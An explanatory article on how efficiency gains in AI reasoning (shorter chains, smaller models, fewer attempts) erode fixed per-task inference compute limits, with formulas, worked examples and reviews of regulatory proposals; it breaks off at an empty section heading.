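# How gains in reasoning efficiency erode fixed limits on the compute an AI may use per task

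## What a per-task compute limit is and who has proposed one

A per-task compute limit is a fixed amount of computation that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may use on one piece of work, such as answering a question or repairing a program. Beyond that amount, a legal duty applies or the work must stop. No law in force sets a numerical limit of this kind, but governments already attach duties to the computation that developers use to build AI models. Since 2025, a handful of researchers have proposed ways to make the rules also cover the computation used to run the models. The difficulty with any fixed limit is that engineers keep finding ways to get the same answer with less computation.

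### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. A model consists largely of a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during *training* until the predictions are good. Running the finished model to get an answer is called *inference*. Both use *compute*, an amount of calculation usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) compares compute to the distance a car travels. The car's speed then corresponds to FLOP per second, which some proposals also limit.

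A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often parts of words. It runs once for each token it writes, adding that token to the text before producing the next, so a longer output takes more compute. Since late 2024, developers have been training models to write a *reasoning chain* before they answer, in which the model works through the problem and can split the task into steps and correct its own mistakes. The chain may be many times longer than the answer, and some providers hide it from the user.

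The compute needed for each token depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses to produce it. Older designs used all of them. Many newer models contain separate blocks called experts and send each token through only a few. The parameters used for a given token are called *active parameters*. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and that the smaller gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active.

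Each active parameter enters into roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. That gives a rule of thumb for the compute a task takes:

**compute per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per attempt × number of attempts**

The last factor is there because a system may try the same problem many times over and keep the best result. Applied to the two gpt-oss models, with illustrative token counts, the formula gives:

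| Active parameters | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 × 10¹³ FLOP |
| 5.1 billion | 50,000 | 1 | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| 5.1 billion | 50,000 | 100 | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| 3.6 billion | 50,000 | 100 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |

The same model can use five thousand times more compute on a question in one setting than in another, with no additional training between the first row and the third.

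The formula is an approximation. To produce each token, a model also processes the preceding text through a mechanism called attention, and in the standard design this work grows with the length of that text. The extra compute is small on short tasks, but over hundreds of thousands of tokens it can be comparable to the rest of the computation. Reading the prompt takes about as much compute per token as writing does, so a question about a very long document may use most of its compute before the first word of the answer. Providers can reduce this by storing the results of reading a text and reusing them. When a model searches the web or runs a program, other machines do that computation and the formula doesn't include it, although the results become more text for the model to read. A second model that scores the attempts also uses compute of its own. Anyone drafting a limit would have to decide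 which of these to count.

### Why regulators count compute, and why they count training

Regulators want to know which models can do serious harm, but they can't observe this directly, and testing for it is slow and incomplete. Compute can serve as a proxy. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that it is the best one available for a first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, it is quantifiable, regulators can learn it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. Pistillo and colleagues add that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies because the largest runs cost many millions of dollars. The correlation is based on *scaling laws*, the observation that a model's prediction errors shrink smoothly as training compute grows. Practical abilities also improve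 with compute, but less smoothly and sometimes in jumps.

The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, enacted later that year, combines the same threshold with a test of company revenue.

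All of these numbers refer to training, which was a natural choice when legislators drafted the first of them. A training run is one large event with one responsible company, and it yields one figure per model. A single request to the finished model used very little compute by comparison. Pistillo and colleagues considered counting the compute of a single inference but judged that it might be impractical, because developers rarely publish the necessary data, the length of the input changes the result, and researchers knew less about how inference compute relates to capability.

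*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compared the AI Act, the revoked executive order and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI, and found that none of them addressed inference. An earlier companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), noted that the literature offered no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute. The survey's sample is small, and only the AI Act is binding law today, but California's threshold, which the survey did not cover, has the same gap. The AI Act does count the inference compute that a developer spends on generating artificial training data, and the code of practice that spells out the Act's requirements obliges developers to take inference compute into account when they assess a model. But no regime sets an amount of inference compute at the point of use that triggers a duty.

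### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, with a chart showing that its score on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more compute on each problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that if using more compute to run a model can substitute for training a bigger one, a developer can stay under a training threshold and still offer the capabilities the threshold was meant to cover. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like a 10²⁷ model when given 10,000 times the inference compute.

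The arithmetic comes from a rule of thumb in the same essay that each order of magnitude of extra inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra training, so four are worth 2.8, or nearly three. Ruiloba Portilla derived almost the same exchange rate from benchmark scores. He found that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, though the token counts he gives for one science benchmark, 1.6 million against 111,300, imply something closer to 1.2. He disagrees with Ord about how far inference can substitute for training. In every period he examined, scores flattened out beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given inference budget. On that evidence, a 10²⁴ model would probably stall well before it reached the level of a 10²⁷ one. Ord acknowledged such plateaus but expected developers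 to keep postponing them.

Some models have come close to the frontier with less training compute than the EU threshold. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched o1's reported performance with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, roughly a third of that threshold. This is good evidence that a training threshold can miss a strong model, but weaker evidence about inference, because it does not separate the effect of long reasoning from that of better training methods.

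### The proposals

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, come closest to measuring what a per-task limit would measure. They define *inference compute per request* as the compute used to answer one user's request, as distinct from the total a provider uses to serve everyone. They want regulators to compare this figure with a baseline and convert any excess into training compute. The baseline is the inference compute of a model whose developer has balanced size against training data most efficiently, and it grows roughly with the square root of training compute. An excess of two or three orders of magnitude counts as about two orders of magnitude of extra training compute. In mathematics and programming, where the gains from inference compute continue for longer, an excess of five or six counts as three or four. Under their proposal, the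 law would treat a model as having crossed the legal threshold if its actual training compute plus this supplement exceeds it.

In their worked example, a model has 10²⁴ FLOP of training and a baseline of 10¹¹ FLOP. If the developer spends 10¹⁵ instead, the supplement is two factors of ten and the model counts as a 10²⁶ one, well over the EU line. The paper describes the step from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ as three factors of ten, when it is four. The baseline is a more serious problem because, by the formula above, a model with 50 billion active parameters needs 10¹¹ FLOP for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens from that model takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, three factors of ten above the baseline, even with no reasoning chain. The scheme would need a baseline for a whole request of some normal length before anyone could apply it. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves caution that heavy inference is expensive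 at scale, so developers may not want to use the loophole, and that a regulator would have hundreds of smaller models to watch at the exchange rate for mathematics and code.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) contains a more compact version of the same idea, a regulatory measure that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. Ord's rule of thumb has this form, with weights of 1 and 0.7 respectively.

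Ord did not want to turn his rule into law. He argued that existing thresholds identify dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody used the object, which is a different and harder thing to regulate. He suggested instead keeping the 10²⁶ training threshold and adding a lower one, for instance 10²⁴, for systems whose later stages of training equip them to benefit from heavy inference. He repeated the suggestion in October 2025, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, acknowledging that it would add complexity and blur the boundary. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the lower threshold would in practice apply to nearly all of them. Ord's proposal also sets no limit on inference, so a company could use any amount of compute on a task without new consequences.

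Caparelli Piochi proposes an "inference budget declaration", in which developers would disclose the largest reasoning budget per call that anyone can configure once the model is in use. They would back it with signed technical specifications and auditable logs, and run their tests for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. The declaration works where a provider runs the model on its own infrastructure. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, he relies instead on a statement in the model's documentation. Declaring the budget per call is a weakness, because a call is one exchange with the model and, as he notes, a single task for an AI agent can involve hundreds of them. A declared ceiling of 100,000 tokens per call would permit 30 million tokens on a task of 300 calls.

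Two further proposals involve monitoring at the data centre. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies report any customer whose inference on a model passes a threshold set above the compute used to train it, unless the customer has authorisation or is a trusted party. For the 10²⁴ model in the earlier example, the threshold would be at least ten trillion tokens. Such a rule would catch large campaigns but almost never a single task. The paper concedes that this monitoring is intrusive and may fail if dangerous work does not need unusual amounts of compute. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) have the same worry about monitoring cloud usage for sudden spikes. They also mention a milder measure, an extra internal review whenever a company deploys a model with extended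 reasoning.

### Limits that trigger duties and limits that stop the work

Under every proposal so far, exceeding the limit means that somebody has to declare, report, test or answer questions. This type of limit is a *trigger*, while a *cap* is a limit that may not be exceeded. The draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, contains both types for training. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, training runs above 10²² FLOP would need declaration, approval and oversight, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

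The clearest proposal to cap the compute used for running models comes from Anthony Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposes a reporting requirement that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, or at a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He also proposes two hard limits, 10²⁷ FLOP for the total compute that goes into any output of an AI model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second while the model runs. The tiers in the essay's *Appendixes* prohibit systems that exceed either limit until an international agreement lifts it.

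Neither number would work as a per-task limit. The total includes the training of every model that contributed to the output, so it mainly restrains training. If that training took 10²⁶ FLOP, a model could still use another 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one answer. The second number limits speed, and a system running just under it for a day would use more than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Aguirre comes closer with a less prominent idea in the same chapter, where he describes chips that perform a licensed amount of inference, measured in time, FLOP or tokens, and then need new permission to continue. Such a licence would be a per-task cap if it were issued separately for each task.

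A cap has to be set more accurately than a trigger. Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, defend training thresholds as a rough first filter, followed by closer review. A trigger set too low wastes some of that review on harmless work, but a cap set too low stops the work itself, perhaps most of the way through a long calculation, with no second stage to correct the mistake.

Enforcing either type of limit requires measuring the compute used per task, and providers already collect some of the data. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon record the tokens used in each request, count reasoning tokens separately, and limit how fast a customer can use tokens. These records supply the token count in the formula, but the active parameter counts of closed models are mostly trade secrets, so a regulator who wanted to measure FLOP would have to demand them. Providers also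 organize the records by request and account, while a single task may involve many of both. Ansari considers this kind of accounting ready for use where the provider cooperates and the user is not especially capable. A determined customer could divide one job among several accounts, and someone running an open-weight model on private hardware would produce no such records.

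## How a fixed limit loses its meaning

A fixed limit would restrict less each year, even if a regulator could see exactly how much compute every task used, because the compute needed for a given piece of work keeps falling. How long the limit stays useful depends on how far it is below the amount needed today and how fast that amount falls.

### Required compute and the crossing time

The *required compute* for a capability at a given date is the least inference compute per task that any available system needs to reach it. The capability has to be defined precisely enough to test, for example as solving 80% of a fixed set of programming problems, so that people can tell whether a system that uses less compute does the same work or slightly easier work. The definition uses the least compute because once a single system can do the work below the limit, anyone with access to it can avoid the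 duty or the ban, even though many people will go on using less efficient systems.

If required compute falls by the same factor g every year, then after t years it is

**C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ**

where C₀ is the required compute on the day the limit takes effect and g is the *efficiency rate*. The capability reaches the limit L when C₀ / gᵗ = L. Rearranging gives gᵗ = C₀ / L, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the crossing time:

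**t = ln(C₀ / L) / ln g**

Suppose a system with 100 billion active parameters writes 50,000 tokens per attempt and makes 20 attempts at each task. By the rule of thumb of two operations per active parameter per token, each attempt uses 10¹⁶ FLOP and the whole task uses 2 × 10¹⁷. Suppose also that no other system can yet do the task with less, and that a legislature sets the limit at 10¹⁷ FLOP per task. If the compute needed for the task falls by a factor of g each year, a system can do it within the limit after about 7.6 months when g is 3, and after about 3.2 months when g is 13.

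A lower limit lasts longer:

| Limit (FLOP) | Share of C₀ | Crossing time if g = 3 | Crossing time if g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1/2 | 7.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1/10 | 2.1 years | 10.8 months |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1/100 | 4.2 years | 1.8 years |

Each tenfold cut in the limit adds the same amount of time, 2.1 years at the slower rate, but also puts more ordinary work over the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Puri's warning that lowering compute thresholds far enough to stop attacks from miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

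By the same formula, if g = 3, a limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP will after two years permit work that originally took 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This assumes efficiency improves as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, which may not be true.

The smooth curve is an idealisation, because required compute stays flat until somebody releases a better system and then drops. When a capability requires only twice the compute the limit allows, one release can bring it within the limit in a day, so the formula is more useful for planning over years than over months.

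### A hundredfold saving

Now suppose that developers cut the reasoning from 50,000 tokens to 10,000, the active parameters from 100 billion to 25 billion, and the attempts from 20 to 4. The task then takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of what it took before, although no single change reduced compute by more than a factor of five. At g = 3, a reduction of this size would take a little over four years.

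The gains multiply only if the system with all the changes still does the task as well as the old one, and each change can undo part of another. For example, a smaller model may need to reason for longer. DeepSeek (2026) released its V4 model in two sizes, Pro with 49 billion active parameters and Flash with 13 billion. Flash achieved comparable results on reasoning tasks when it had a larger thinking budget, but it had less knowledge and still trailed Pro on the hardest tasks for AI agents. Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as Flash, so Flash would save no compute if it needed 3.8 times as many tokens.

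The number of attempts needed also depends on the size of the model and the length of its reasoning chain. Suppose each attempt has a 14% chance of success, independently of the others, and a program can recognise a correct answer. At least one of twenty attempts will then succeed about 95% of the time. To do as well with four attempts, the system would need a success rate of 53% per attempt. But a smaller model and a shorter reasoning chain would both tend to lower the rate. If they halved it to 7%, the system would need about 42 attempts. Compute per attempt would fall by a factor of twenty, but compute for the whole task would fall by a factor of only about nine and a half.

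Some savings also overlap. When a developer trains a small model on a large model's concise solutions, the same training run can reduce both parameters and tokens. If one study attributes the gain to smaller models and another attributes it to shorter reasoning, multiplying their results counts it twice. Gains can also reinforce each other, since better training may both shorten the reasoning and raise the success rate. The only safe way to measure the total saving is to compare whole systems at the same success rate.

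### Which savings lower a FLOP count

Many improvements that make AI cheaper or faster leave the number of operations per task unchanged, so they don't bring a capability any closer to fitting within a limit set in FLOP.

| Improvement | Operations per task | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning, smaller models, fewer attempts | Fall | Price, time and energy usually fall |
| Cheaper chips | Unchanged | Price falls |
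| Serving many requests together | Unchanged | Price and energy fall |
| Lower numerical precision | Unchanged if all operations count equally | Price, time and energy usually fall |
| Reusing a stored prompt | Fall | Price and time fall |
| Sparse attention | Fall, mostly on long texts | Price and time fall |
| Speculative decoding | Usually rise | Time falls, energy often falls |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two kinds of progress in a simple model of training. Hardware price performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations yield. In the paper's example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold fall. Over roughly that period, better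 algorithms halved the necessary operations every nine months, a factor of 40 in four years, and chips doubled their operations per dollar every two years, a further factor of four. A limit set in operations (FLOP) would have reflected the 40-fold fall in operations but not the rest of the fall in cost.

Price data therefore tend to overstate g. Gundlach and colleagues, quoted in the February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looked only at open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They arrived at a factor of about 3 per year. Even this figure can include gains from faster serving, which don't reduce operations. According to the essay, a FLOP measure would not show such gains, and they have a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't have fewer than one bit. The essay also warns that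 one saving can be counted twice, as better hardware and as better algorithms, if new chips support a shorter number format and engineers then adapt a model to it.

**Faster serving.** To write a token, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 chip running a model for one user performs about 10 operations for each byte it fetches, though it could perform about 316 in the same time. Providers therefore process many users' requests together, so that one fetch serves them all. This lowers the energy and price per token, but the chip must still do separate multiplications for each user's tokens.

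The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* offer a counting method that gives the same result. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the hours of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Serving the model more efficiently raises that share and shortens the hours, so the product stays the same.

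**Lower precision.** Developers can store and multiply a model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The chip can then perform the same operations faster, but whether the count changes depends on the accounting rule. The Commission's guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision. California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a developer can't lower its count by switching to whole-number arithmetic. DeepSeek, by contrast, reports its savings in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which converts operations to an 8-bit standard. If a per-task rule counted a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, moving from 16 bits to 4 would cut the example's count from 2 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That would bring it under the limit with no change in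 the work done.

Both legal definitions apply to training, and a per-task limit would need tighter definitions. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. In the example, a 30% error in C₀ would move the crossing date by almost three months out of a total of 7.6 months at g = 3.

**Stored prompts.** Reusing the stored results of reading a text, which DeepSeek keeps on disk, saves the most computation when many requests begin with the same text. Suppose all 20 attempts in the example start from the same 50,000-token document. Reading it afresh each time would add 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and double the total, while reading it once would add only 10¹⁶. The savings in operations are real, but a limit then needs a rule for whose total includes the first reading when another customer's request created the stored copy. Anthropic's usage records provide part of the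 data for such a rule because, as Ansari documents, they list the tokens written to storage separately from the tokens read from it.

**Sparse attention.** DeepSeek-V4 reduces the computation that attention adds on long texts by compressing the earlier text and, in some layers, using only selected parts of it. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and V4-Flash needs 10%, by DeepSeek's count of 8-bit-equivalent operations. The rule of thumb, which counts only active parameters, would show compute per token rising from V3.2 to V4-Pro because V4-Pro has more of them.

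A regulator who relies on the rule of thumb needs to know when it fails. The Commission says the compute for long contexts is negligible if a model's parameter count is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a million tokens, the threshold is about 83,000 parameters, so every modern language model passes, including those for which DeepSeek calls attention the dominant bottleneck. The test is far too lenient to show whether a long task has crossed a per-task limit.

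**Speculative decoding.** Here a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps them up to the first one it rejects and then adds a token of its own. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, showed that this can be done without changing the distribution of the large model's output. It saves time because the weights are fetched once for several tokens, but the work on rejected guesses is wasted. If α is the chance that the large model accepts a guess, γ the number of guesses per pass and ĉ the small model's operations per token relative to the large one's, the number of operations changes by the factor

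**(1 − α)(γĉ + γ + 1) / (1 − α^(γ+1))**

With five guesses, an acceptance rate of 80% and a small model that uses negligible compute, the technique produces text 3.69 times faster but uses 1.63 times as many operations. Switching it on would push a task that took 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP over the limit of 10¹⁷ without improving the answer. Required compute would not rise, because it is the minimum the task needs and the provider could still do the task with the technique off. A cap would therefore encourage providers to offer slower service with no gain in safety.

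Researchers disagree on how to count these operations. *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (2026) counts one token's worth of operations for each pass of the large model, however many guesses the pass checks. By that method, the same five guesses would cut the large model's operations to 27% of the ordinary amount. This may be a reasonable proxy for time, but each guess needs its own multiplications, so Leviathan and colleagues' count is the right one for a limit in FLOP. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) drafts continuations for several possible outcomes of a check before the check has finished, which saves even more time but uses even more operations.

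Energy would be a poor substitute for counting operations. Ma and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the best form of speculative decoding for each cut the energy used to write text for a single user by a median of 54%. On Qwen3-14B, which uses all its parameters for every token, the best saving fell from 54% with one request to 18% with 64 served together, and some drafting methods used more energy than ordinary decoding when batches were large. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) found variants that were faster than ordinary decoding but used more energy. Token records would not be an adequate substitute either, because a bill for finished text does not show how many guesses the model discarded. Ansari considered a mechanism to account for the small model's work for his survey of governance tools, but left it out because no provider offered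 one and he found at most one academic source.

### From training thresholds to inference

The idea that efficiency undermines compute rules is older than reasoning models. Pilz and colleagues described two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given capability over time. The *performance effect* is that any given budget buys more capability, so those with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first. In their example, a large company is the first to train a model with "Capability X", a firm with a moderate budget can do so later, and eventually an individual can.

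Under a per-task limit, the access effect means that C(t) falls below L, and the performance effect means that a system can do more while staying under L. The crossing time is then a period of warning. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences against a dangerous capability depend on how long the capability takes to spread from the first developers to malicious or careless users, and that governments should use that time to prepare. If the limit were half the required compute, governments would have less than eight months, even at the slower rate in the example.

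Their model initially assumes that every actor spends a constant amount, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves, though they later relax these assumptions. The last assumption is the least realistic for inference, because users of an open-weight model benefit from its efficiency without paying to train it. They also point out that the performance effect weakens where a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains on that task mostly widen access.

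In an April 2026 paper on hardware, Ansari applied the same reasoning to training thresholds and concluded that rules tied only to training compute would need continual adjustment and, eventually, capability tests alongside them. In September he extended the argument to inference. Better algorithms reduce the compute that capable inference needs. A mechanism that detects capable inference only by its compute has to be set to the amount needed today, and later systems will do the same work without triggering it. He applies this to some of his own proposals, including parts of token accounting and the monitoring of inference across data centres, and says their readiness holds only at present levels of capability.

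The logic is sound for any capability that stays fixed while the compute it requires falls. No one has to cheat, because a company that switches to a more efficient model for ordinary commercial reasons will also drop below the limit. His evidence for how fast this happens is weaker. He says that training compute for a fixed capability falls by about a factor of three a year on the most demanding benchmarks, and that the cost of a given capability is falling even faster for inference. But cheaper chips and better serving also lower cost, so a limit set in FLOP may erode more slowly than prices fall. His argument also doesn't cover the newest capabilities, whose use of compute per task has been rising.

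Writers from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Google DeepMind argue that if better pre-training algorithms were the only change, policymakers could simply update a training compute threshold periodically. They doubt that this will be enough, because developers keep adding new methods whose effects on capability nobody can yet calculate from the compute involved. Whether periodic updates would work for a per-task limit depends on whether g is steady enough to predict, which in turn depends on where the savings come from. Shorter reasoning chains, smaller models and better search methods can arrive at different times, and each may work well on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

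## Shorter reasoning chains

Reasoning chains are often longer than the problem needs, largely because of how developers train models. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attempt that finds the answer in 2,000 tokens and spends another 18,000 checking it therefore scores the same as one that stops at 2,000. If the checking corrects even one attempt in a hundred, longer attempts score slightly better on average, so training reinforces them even though they use ten times as many tokens.

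Some training methods also bias models toward longer wrong attempts. The original form of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, spreads each attempt's score over its tokens. Each token in a wrong 10,000-token attempt therefore gets a tenth of the correction it would get in a wrong 1,000-token attempt, so the model learns to avoid short failures faster than long ones. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* describes substantial redundancy in chains produced by reinforcement learning. If much of a chain is redundant, a model can do the same work with less compute.

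### Charging for length

Developers can make length count in the score. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this in early 2025 for its model Kimi k1.5. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training compares their lengths. If n is the length of one attempt, and n_min and n_max are the shortest and longest in the group, then

**λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)**

A correct attempt receives λ in addition to its ordinary score. A wrong attempt receives λ only when λ is negative, so the model earns nothing by being wrong quickly. For a group of five attempts, the formula gives:

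| Tokens | Answer | λ | Length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Correct | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3,000 | Wrong | +0.375 | 0 |
| 4,000 | Correct | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 9,000 | Wrong | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 10,000 | Correct | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Moonshot multiplies the length term by a weight before adding it. With a weight of 1, the longest correct attempt would still total 0.5, more than either wrong attempt. The term compares only attempts at the same problem, so a hard problem on which every attempt takes about 30,000 tokens is no worse for the model's score than an easy one. Moonshot left the term out at the start of training because it slowed early learning.

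Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, measured length against a target instead. They added an instruction to each problem to think for a certain number of tokens, chosen at random between 100 and 4,000, and scored the attempt as

**score = correct − α × |target − n|**

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and α is 0.0003. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 1 if it takes exactly 1,000, 0.7 if it takes 2,000, and about 0 if it takes 4,333. A correct answer in 200 tokens also loses 0.24, which teaches the model to pad easy problems. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version with

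**score = correct × clip(α × (target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)**

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. If α is the same and the target is 2,000, a correct answer scores 0.5 at the target, 0.8 at 1,000 tokens and 0.2 at 3,000. A wrong answer always scores 0. The target now works as a soft ceiling, and the model gains by finishing early.

Their model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters. The exact-length version scored about 1% below the same model trained without length control, and most of the loss was on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The ceiling version matched that model, and often used as little as half the tokens of the exact-length version. But the model without length control had also learned to keep its reasoning within 4,000 tokens. The ceiling version still trailed the original model, which was trained with room for 24,000 tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck predicted,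 but did not show, that longer training would close that gap.

The model also followed instructions about length. On mathematics, its average output was within about 3% of the requested length, though on unfamiliar subjects the error was 20 to 40%. A company subject to a per-task cap could train its model this way to plan reasoning that fits under the cap.

Larger developers have adopted variations. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact-length score and then about 100 with the ceiling, at budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several newer recipes. Kimi K3's training lowers the score of an attempt that exceeds a token budget for its problem, and the budget includes the text the model writes to operate tools. Training for Inkling, from Thinking Machines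 Lab, applies a penalty per token that depends on how much effort the user requests. Other methods in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) penalize long answers less, to leave room for hard questions, or adjust the penalty during training as the model's accuracy changes.

Moonshot also tried a simpler method that needs no change to the score. Kimi k1.5 answered each problem eight times, and the developers trained it to imitate the shortest correct answer. Attempts at the same problem vary in length, so the shortest can be much shorter than the average. But if only one of the eight attempts is correct, the model is trained on that answer however long it is, and learns little about being brief. The method therefore shortens reasoning most on problems the model already solves reliably.

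### Stopping early, or not reasoning at all

A provider can also shorten a finished model's reasoning chains. The crudest way is to cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and make the model answer. Aggarwal and Welleck applied a version of this to the model they had built L1 from. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, that model scored 20 to 25 percentage points lower than L1, partly because the cut often came in the middle of a step. Cutting the reasoning off can work better when it is also done during training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used this method to control length and found no gain from replacing it with a length penalty.

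A more careful rule is to pause the model at intervals, ask for a provisional answer, and end the reasoning when several answers in a row agree. Suppose a chain would run to 50,000 tokens but the model reaches its final answer after 15,000. If the provider checks every 2,000 tokens and requires three matching answers, the reasoning stops at 20,000. At 20 tokens each, the ten checks add 200 tokens, so the rule saves about 60%. However, it can stop the model on a wrong answer that the model would have corrected later.

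The equivalent for an agent, which works through many rounds of commands and results, is to stop checking finished work. Sun and colleagues counted how often Claude Sonnet 5 verified its work on command-line tasks that it solved at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings. It averaged 6.6 checks per task at the lowest setting and 12.3 at the highest.

Some questions need no reasoning chain, and several developers now let the model decide whether to use one. Anthropic introduced "adaptive thinking" with Claude Opus 4.6, which judges from context how much to reason. Models do not yet seem good at choosing before they start. When Sun and colleagues asked models to pick a reasoning level from the task description, the results were not consistently better than picking at random. Switching reasoning off can also make a task more expensive. On a set of tasks it could solve at every setting,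 GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation, made 21.5 calls per task without reasoning and 5.4 with a little. It cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning, mainly because each call had to process the growing record of earlier ones.

Sun and colleagues simulated a policy that starts at the lowest reasoning level and retries at the highest only if an outside check finds the answer wrong. Compared with always using the highest level, the median saving in average cost was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on graduate-level science questions and 15.5% on software repairs, with success rates at least as high. But a task that fails at the low level uses the compute of both attempts, so the policy raises the total on the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to reach a per-task limit.

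### Reasoning in internal states

A model passes long lists of numbers through its layers before it writes each token. Turning the result into a single token discards most of that information. Some experimental models instead feed the numbers back into their layers and keep working without writing anything. A related design, the looped transformer, runs the same layers several times for each token, so the model can do more of its reasoning before it writes.

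Some released models use this design, though not the strongest ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reported in November that Thinking Machines Lab had released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight looped transformer. It scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a good result for its number of active parameters, but the leading models had scored 53 in September.

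Looping would make the rule of thumb for compute inaccurate. If a model with 10 billion active parameters runs all its layers four times per token, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token instead of the 2 × 10¹⁰ the rule predicts. Replacing a 20,000-token chain without looping with a 5,000-token chain from this model would save no compute, but a regulator who counted only tokens and active parameters would record a fourfold saving. A FLOP limit would have to count every pass through the layers.

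Ordinary models are also getting better at reasoning within a single pass. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that this could let them solve problems with fewer tokens but may require larger models, which use more compute per token.

### Fewer tokens, but more expensive ones

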